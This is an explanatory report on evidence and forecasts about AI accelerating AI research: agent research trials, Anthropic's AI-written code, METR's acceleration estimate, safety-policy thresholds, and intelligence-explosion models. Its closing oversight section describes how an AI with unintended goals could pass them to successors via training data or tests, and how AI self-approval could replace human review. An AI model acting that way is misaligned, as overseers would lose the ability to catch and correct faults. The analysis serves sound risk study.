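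They then gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days and had too little left to test its best idea properly. It used real data better than the Claude agent had, but it still produced nothing new of importance.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. These biases could affect a borderline paper's score, but they probably don't explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

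A bigger weakness is that the experiment had no human comparison. The original researchers had months and used far more computing power for training. Nobody asked another expert to answer the same questions in six days, so we don't know whether a person would have done better. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed.

### Do the results conflict?

Claude beat the experts on TasteVal but failed both shadow evaluations. Part of the difference comes from the models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had compute multipliers of only 0.84 and 0.59 on TasteVal. A newer model would probably do better on the two research questions but might still not write an acceptable paper.

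Differences between the models don't fully explain the results, however. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8's final scores were about as good as the experts', though it used slightly more computing. In the shadow evaluations, the same model came nowhere near producing an acceptable paper. The best explanation is that the two experiments measure different abilities. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had an exact goal and got a reliable score for each solution. In the shadow evaluations, it had to choose the data, decide what to measure and work out what would count as an answer.

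Two other comparisons, in which the same model had less help from people, support this explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four TasteVal tasks that hid the score and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts who set the baseline had not faced the harder version. But in the weak-to-strong study, agents similarly recovered much less of the gap without starting directions.

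The agents also tended to draw conclusions from too little evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether a TasteVal result was due to chance, and the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped good ideas after tests that were too small to show whether the ideas worked. This habit does less harm on TasteVal, where the scores are reliable, than in research where one misleading result can end a promising line of work.

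Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by trying a very large number of ideas. As with AlphaCode's samples, this helps only if there is a way to pick out the good ones. The score could serve that purpose in the weak-to-strong study, but without a score, somebody would have to read every paper to find a good one.

An AI reviewer could do that reading if it could tell good research from bad. The reviewing agents in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could use a reliable reviewer to train better research agents through reinforcement learning. Open-ended research would then have the kind of evaluator that has helped models improve at programming.

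In the later *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers by agents that had chosen their own questions, and mostly placed them at workshop level, below a conference's main program. The two reviewers gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviewers may be wrong about both, but the pattern fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents were better at running experiments than at finding something new to say.

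It is unclear how much these weaknesses slow AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a predefined score.

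## One company's use of AI to build AI: Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI speeds up work at a leading AI company comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 the company published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. Between August and October it let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI. Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work, mostly because those figures measure something different.

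### How much code Claude writes

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted only lines that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code count too.

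Output rose along with Claude's share of the code, which didn't have to happen, since Claude could have just replaced typing that people used to do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own.

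Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of them, the other 160 lines would be more than the engineer's whole daily output in 2024. People are probably not writing more code by hand than before, so Claude's true share may be well above 80%. The remainder also includes code that other software generated automatically.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of merged code and not its quality. For example, code that needlessly duplicates an existing routine still counts.

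Some of the extra code is useful but would not have been written without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

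### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate figure for coding would not give the speed of research, because coding is only part of the work. Computer scientists describe the general problem with *Amdahl's law*. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction *p* of it becomes *s* times as fast. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

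If 90% of a 100-hour job runs ten times as fast, that part falls from 90 hours to 9. The other 10 hours don't change, so the job takes 19 hours and the speedup is about 5.3. Running the 90% a hundred times as fast would raise the speedup only to about 9.2. The speedup can never exceed 10, because the job always takes at least 10 hours.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude read every proposed change before it merges, which speeds up part of the review. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is impressive because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

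Some parts of research are slower than code review. A two-week training run still takes two weeks even if Claude wrote the program in an hour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering multiplies the overall pace of AI progress by only about 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is just one kind of labor that research needs, and experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms may account for only 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. If the share is 70%, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve raises the overall pace of progress by 70%.

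Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. It puts choosing directions at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and the rest took no time, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup. But the rest includes waiting for experiments to finish, and a better programmer can shorten that wait only by making the experiments more efficient or running fewer.

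### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued on 8 July 2026 that the eightfold figure still implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. METR's *Notes* summarize his argument.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and merge twice as much code. To merge eight times as much under these assumptions, the researcher must have spent at least seven-eighths of the day coding before the change.

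A more likely explanation is that people now use more code for each project. When code takes little time to write, it makes sense to build a tool for a single experiment or test an idea that would not have been worth a day's programming. The extra code has some value, though less per line than the code people would have written anyway.

A common formula in economics shows how such reasoning can work. If coding took a fraction *a* of the researcher's time, and the amount of other work stays the same, then

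gain in output = (gain in code)^a

With *a* at one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code grows only fourfold and output doubles. If coding took only a quarter of researchers' time, eight times as much code gives about 1.7 times the output. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how researchers spent their time before and how much of the new code is useful.

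Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. In the discussion of the note, one participant said they could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. Such a team would produce much more code while finding hardly any more good ideas.

### Developers who thought they were faster

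People's own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could, but afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Part of the delay may have come from learning to use the tools. In a conference discussion that AI Engineer published, an audience member recalled measurements at Meta in which productivity followed a J-shaped curve, getting worse before it got better. The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used models that predate agents able to work for hours without help. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still relevant, because newer models don't make people better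 at judging their own speed.

In a follow-up study, METR estimated in early 2026 that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR changed the experiment's design as a result.

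METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

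The 1.8-fold gain is between two models, not between working with and without AI, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. The task also had a clear score, like the speed tests on which agents do best. But the gain is large, and the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also studied the results of this work by estimating how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze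 the data.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can compare models even after some of the benchmarks have become too easy. To look for acceleration, researchers split the record at some date, fit a straight line to the scores on each side, and compare the slopes:

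acceleration = later slope / earlier slope

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration would be 1.9 if, for example, the index rose by 15 points a year before the split and 28.5 points a year after it. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

The choice of split can change the ratio a great deal. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne reports that, in results for Claude Mythos Preview from earlier in the year, splitting the record at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.86, while splitting it at the later Opus 4.6 gave 4.28. A late split leaves few models on the later side, so one unusually strong model can make the line very steep.

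METR had more data because Anthropic shared results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. In its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had recently reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Public models alone would have given weaker evidence that progress had sped up at all.

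Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for faults in the measure. AECI favors tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were.

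The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to build an evaluator for. METR was unsure how far it extends to broader work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that there was also some disagreement within METR's team.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it, but called this estimate very uncertain. An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, then without AI the company would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

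METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the faster rate. Larger training runs usually give better models, but Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so the old rate includes the effect of ordinary growth in compute. Compute could explain a faster rate only if it had also grown faster.

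With compute ruled out, the acceleration could still have causes other than AI. Researchers can have good ideas without AI, and a company can hire more researchers. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method with much less help from AI than they have now. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

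Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae says METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

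A 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work ran 12 times as fast, a 100-hour project would take about 50 hours, with 45 for the unchanged part and 5 for the rest. But the 12 is too unreliable for more precise calculations, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

The Indian Express reports that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers told METR of "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

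This fits the agents' record in controlled experiments, where they did well once people had chosen the problem and how to score it. It is also close to the 2011 prediction by Karnofsky, who gave feedback on Anthropic's June article, that people and computers would improve AI together. He thought such a process was unlikely to produce a sudden jump, whereas METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about that, because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

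### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the most important parts of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on evidence it couldn't show.

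Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

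The argument about risk is serious, because a competitor would want a list of the methods that worked best. It also coincided with Anthropic's commercial interest while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for any given redaction. Some critics also saw a contradiction in Anthropic speeding up its research while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

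Since the public has to rely on METR's judgment, METR's independence matters more than usual. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lose it access to companies in the future. It also disclosed that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

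### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

These estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach it. Anthropic could have a model capable of replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the rate of progress could double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate.

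A doubling of progress counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend, if it continued, seems likely to bring even faster progress. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Because of Amdahl's law, researchers might have to become far more than twice as productive before progress doubled.

In May 2026 METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR objected that a staff survey had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before AI could do all of the research itself.

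Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The policy treats 1.97 and 2 differently, but the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to matter in practice.

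Anthropic's position then changed quickly, as its filings for the share sale show:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might be about to meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last filing, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. On 9 November, the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the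 filing was about where the company's research was heading.

Acting on expectations makes sense here because a benchmark score reflects research done months earlier, so a company that waited for the scores to double would react too late. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot examine a forecast that Anthropic keeps secret, as they could a score. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. At least one informed outsider, METR's Ajeya Cotra, thought the company had good reason. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as concluding from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

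Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

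### OpenAI's and Google's statements

OpenAI and Google also say that AI helps them build AI, but their figures measure different things. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. OpenAI measures how often agents complete its researchers' tasks, which shows how much work the agents can take over, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result.

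Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. This is lower than Anthropic's 80%, but the companies may count AI-written code differently. Google DeepMind has not quantified recursive self-improvement's contribution to Gemini 4. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gained much less speed from AI than its rivals did because its models were worse at coding and research. It adds that the gain could be much larger if most of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models.

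## What full automation of AI research would do: a forecast worked through

In late 2026, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still decided what the research was for. Full automation would hand that job to AI as well. In November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI capable of replacing the researchers would probably arrive in 2027. How fast progress would go after that depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much of the research has to wait for computers.

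### The jobs that AI would have to take over

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes on week-long tasks. Its researchers have to:

1. choose a question, such as whether the model forgets its instructions after the second day
2. design an experiment that could answer it
3. write the code
4. run the experiment and repair whatever breaks
5. interpret the results, including whether a gain is real or just luck
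6. decide whether to use the finding in the next model, and train that model.

Full automation means that AI does all six jobs and never has to wait for a person. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, although people still decide which ones to pursue.

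A company could also keep its researchers even after AI could replace them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes automation from *automatability*, the point at which AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs such distinctions. In a note on the economics paper, METR (2026) points out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to better AI, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, and others only for a process that needs no people. AISI uses it to mean full automation. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

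### The AI Futures Project's milestones and dates

The group forecasts several milestones, and defines two of them by what a company would choose to give up:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.
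- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

A SAR would not necessarily bring full automation. The definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so a company with a SAR might still do better by keeping some human researchers to work alongside it.

The group has moved its dates by more than a year in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a SAR before 2029.

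Then METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a chance below 4% of that speedup by November. Lifland's median date for a SAR had been around 2030, but all the forecasters now expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

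### How the forecast works

The group's main model estimates how much *effective compute* an AI would need to become an Automated Coder, then simulates how research speeds up as AI does more of it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the compute an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The group originally used METR's time horizons to set this requirement, but nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to use how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, because a speedup of 1 means no help, and extrapolate the remaining gain from how fast it doubles. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubles every year, the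 speedup rises to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 over the next four years.

In November the forecasters compared the main model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much speedup each point of AI capability adds | July or December 2027 |
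| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Run the main model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. The forecasters ran the model with many settings and discarded the runs that did not reach a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. Such a speedup was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are unusually fast. If progress sped up for a reason the model leaves out, those runs match the present by accident and are a poor guide to 2027. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

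The simpler methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several use data from Anthropic. The forecasters also say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. If the true acceleration was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, not 1.7.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are reacting to news they should have expected months earlier. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

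### A simple feedback model

A SAR could arrive in 2027 without an explosion afterwards. To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and research speed doubles whenever software quality doubles. Improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The number *r*, which economists call the returns to research effort, is higher when improvements stay easy to find.

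After each doubling, the AI has 2^(1/r) times as much work to do and does it twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 |
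| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 |

When *r* is 1, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty. When *r* is 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the last, and the times add up to

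6 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20 months

The gains from Yudkowsky's compiler shrank at every step, so their total was finite. In this model, each gain is a doubling that takes less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into 20 months.

That is not a realistic prediction, because the 20th doubling would take about six hours and the 40th about 21 seconds, while Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Software also has limits, since a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. The useful result is that progress speeds up as long as *r* stays above 1, but *r* could fall below 1 long before anything became infinite.

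### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of historical data from three areas of AI research, which found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

The forecast depends heavily on where *r* falls between 1.2 and 1.9. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes six months, progress becomes ten times as fast after 19 months when *r* is 1.9, and after just over four years when *r* is 1.2.

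Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate *r* from two growth rates:

r = log(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research inputs)

The research inputs are people and computing power. If efficiency and inputs both triple in a year, *r* is 1, which is the value the researchers use. But they also collect estimates of yearly efficiency growth, which range from 2.5-fold for the initial training of large models to 10-fold for the whole development process. If inputs triple, *r* is 0.83 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. We therefore can't tell from the available data whether progress would slow down or keep accelerating under full automation.

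All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, and an AI workforce could behave differently. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models that treat many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how cheaply it does them. Making an AI cheaper to run provides more copies of it, but may not help with a task that no copy can do.

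### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a better AI system speeds up research less than it does in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code appeared in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

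The fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the researchers think each point now adds more than it used to. In September they concluded that the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is more skeptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, a gap that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

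Naam argued in September, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR has since found strong evidence that progress did accelerate at Anthropic. In November Naam replied with OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The two findings are compatible because agents that often need help can still speed up a company whose researchers can provide it. But such agents are further from replacing those researchers than METR's result alone might suggest.

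### Experiments need chips

The simple model assumes that research speeds up in step with the software, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Suppose AI labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the quality of the software then multiplies research speed by only √2, or about 1.41. If *r* is 2, the next doubling also needs 1.41 times as much research, so it takes as long as the last. The assumptions that gave infinite progress in 20 months now give one doubling every six months indefinitely. If AI labor can't replace computing power at all, even a million extra AI researchers wouldn't speed up research, because they would be waiting for chips.

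There are several good replies. Better algorithms can let experiments run on less computing power, and researchers can often predict from small models what will work in large ones. The world's supply of AI chips is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, so real companies aren't limited to a fixed number. But Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, and an attempt to measure how well labor can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

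Past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, a company with a fixed number of chips would gain less and less from new ideas. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were looking for them. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have had a reason to look for different ideas.

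### Other reasons progress might stay slower

Training takes time even when chips are plentiful. Suppose every doubling in the *r* = 2 example needs a new training run of three months. The first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months as before, and every later doubling also takes 3 months. This limit would prevent an explosion, but software quality would still rise 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the start. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this could go.

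Ideas may also run out faster than past data suggest. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This increase alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since it occurs in the simple model even when *r* is 2. An explosion depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

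The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 by combining great persistence with superhuman abilities. The comparison is weakest on evaluation, because testing an idea for training a large model takes far longer than checking a proof.

For this reason, the acceleration might be limited to work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" version in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms, coding and mathematics but much more slowly at other work. A shortage of data could have this effect. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to be too small to support even the current pace after 2028. Reinforcement learning with automatic tests can make up for the shortage in programming, but in biology, training may have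 to wait for laboratory results. By Amdahl's law, a narrow acceleration could also run out if AI sped up only some parts of model training.

Human review is another limit, and it is already a bottleneck for Anthropic's code. Anthropic reports that its staff also produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Review differs from the other limits because a company can remove it by letting AI approve its own work. If a competitor has already done so, careful review puts the company at a disadvantage, and it may be tempted to drop review before it has a good replacement.

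### What would happen to oversight

Faster progress would leave less time to test each new model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks. In the *r* = 2 example, the fourth doubling takes about nine weeks, so a similar investigation would be out of date before it ended. AISI warns that progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards.

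AI could do some of that work faster too. Chan and colleagues think defenses might keep up with attacks in computer security, where both consist mostly of software. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

Full automation would also change who shapes each new model. Today a researcher who chooses the training data and reads the results has many chances to notice something strange. If AI did this work, people would lose those chances and, eventually, the expertise to recognize a problem. An AI with goals its developers did not intend could pass those goals on to its successor through the training data or the tests.

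Such faults could accumulate. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that testing misses. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such fault is 40%. If every doubling produces a new generation, ten generations take five years when *r* is 1 but only 20 months when *r* is 2. The chance of missing a serious fault in each generation would probably also rise, because there would be less time for testing.

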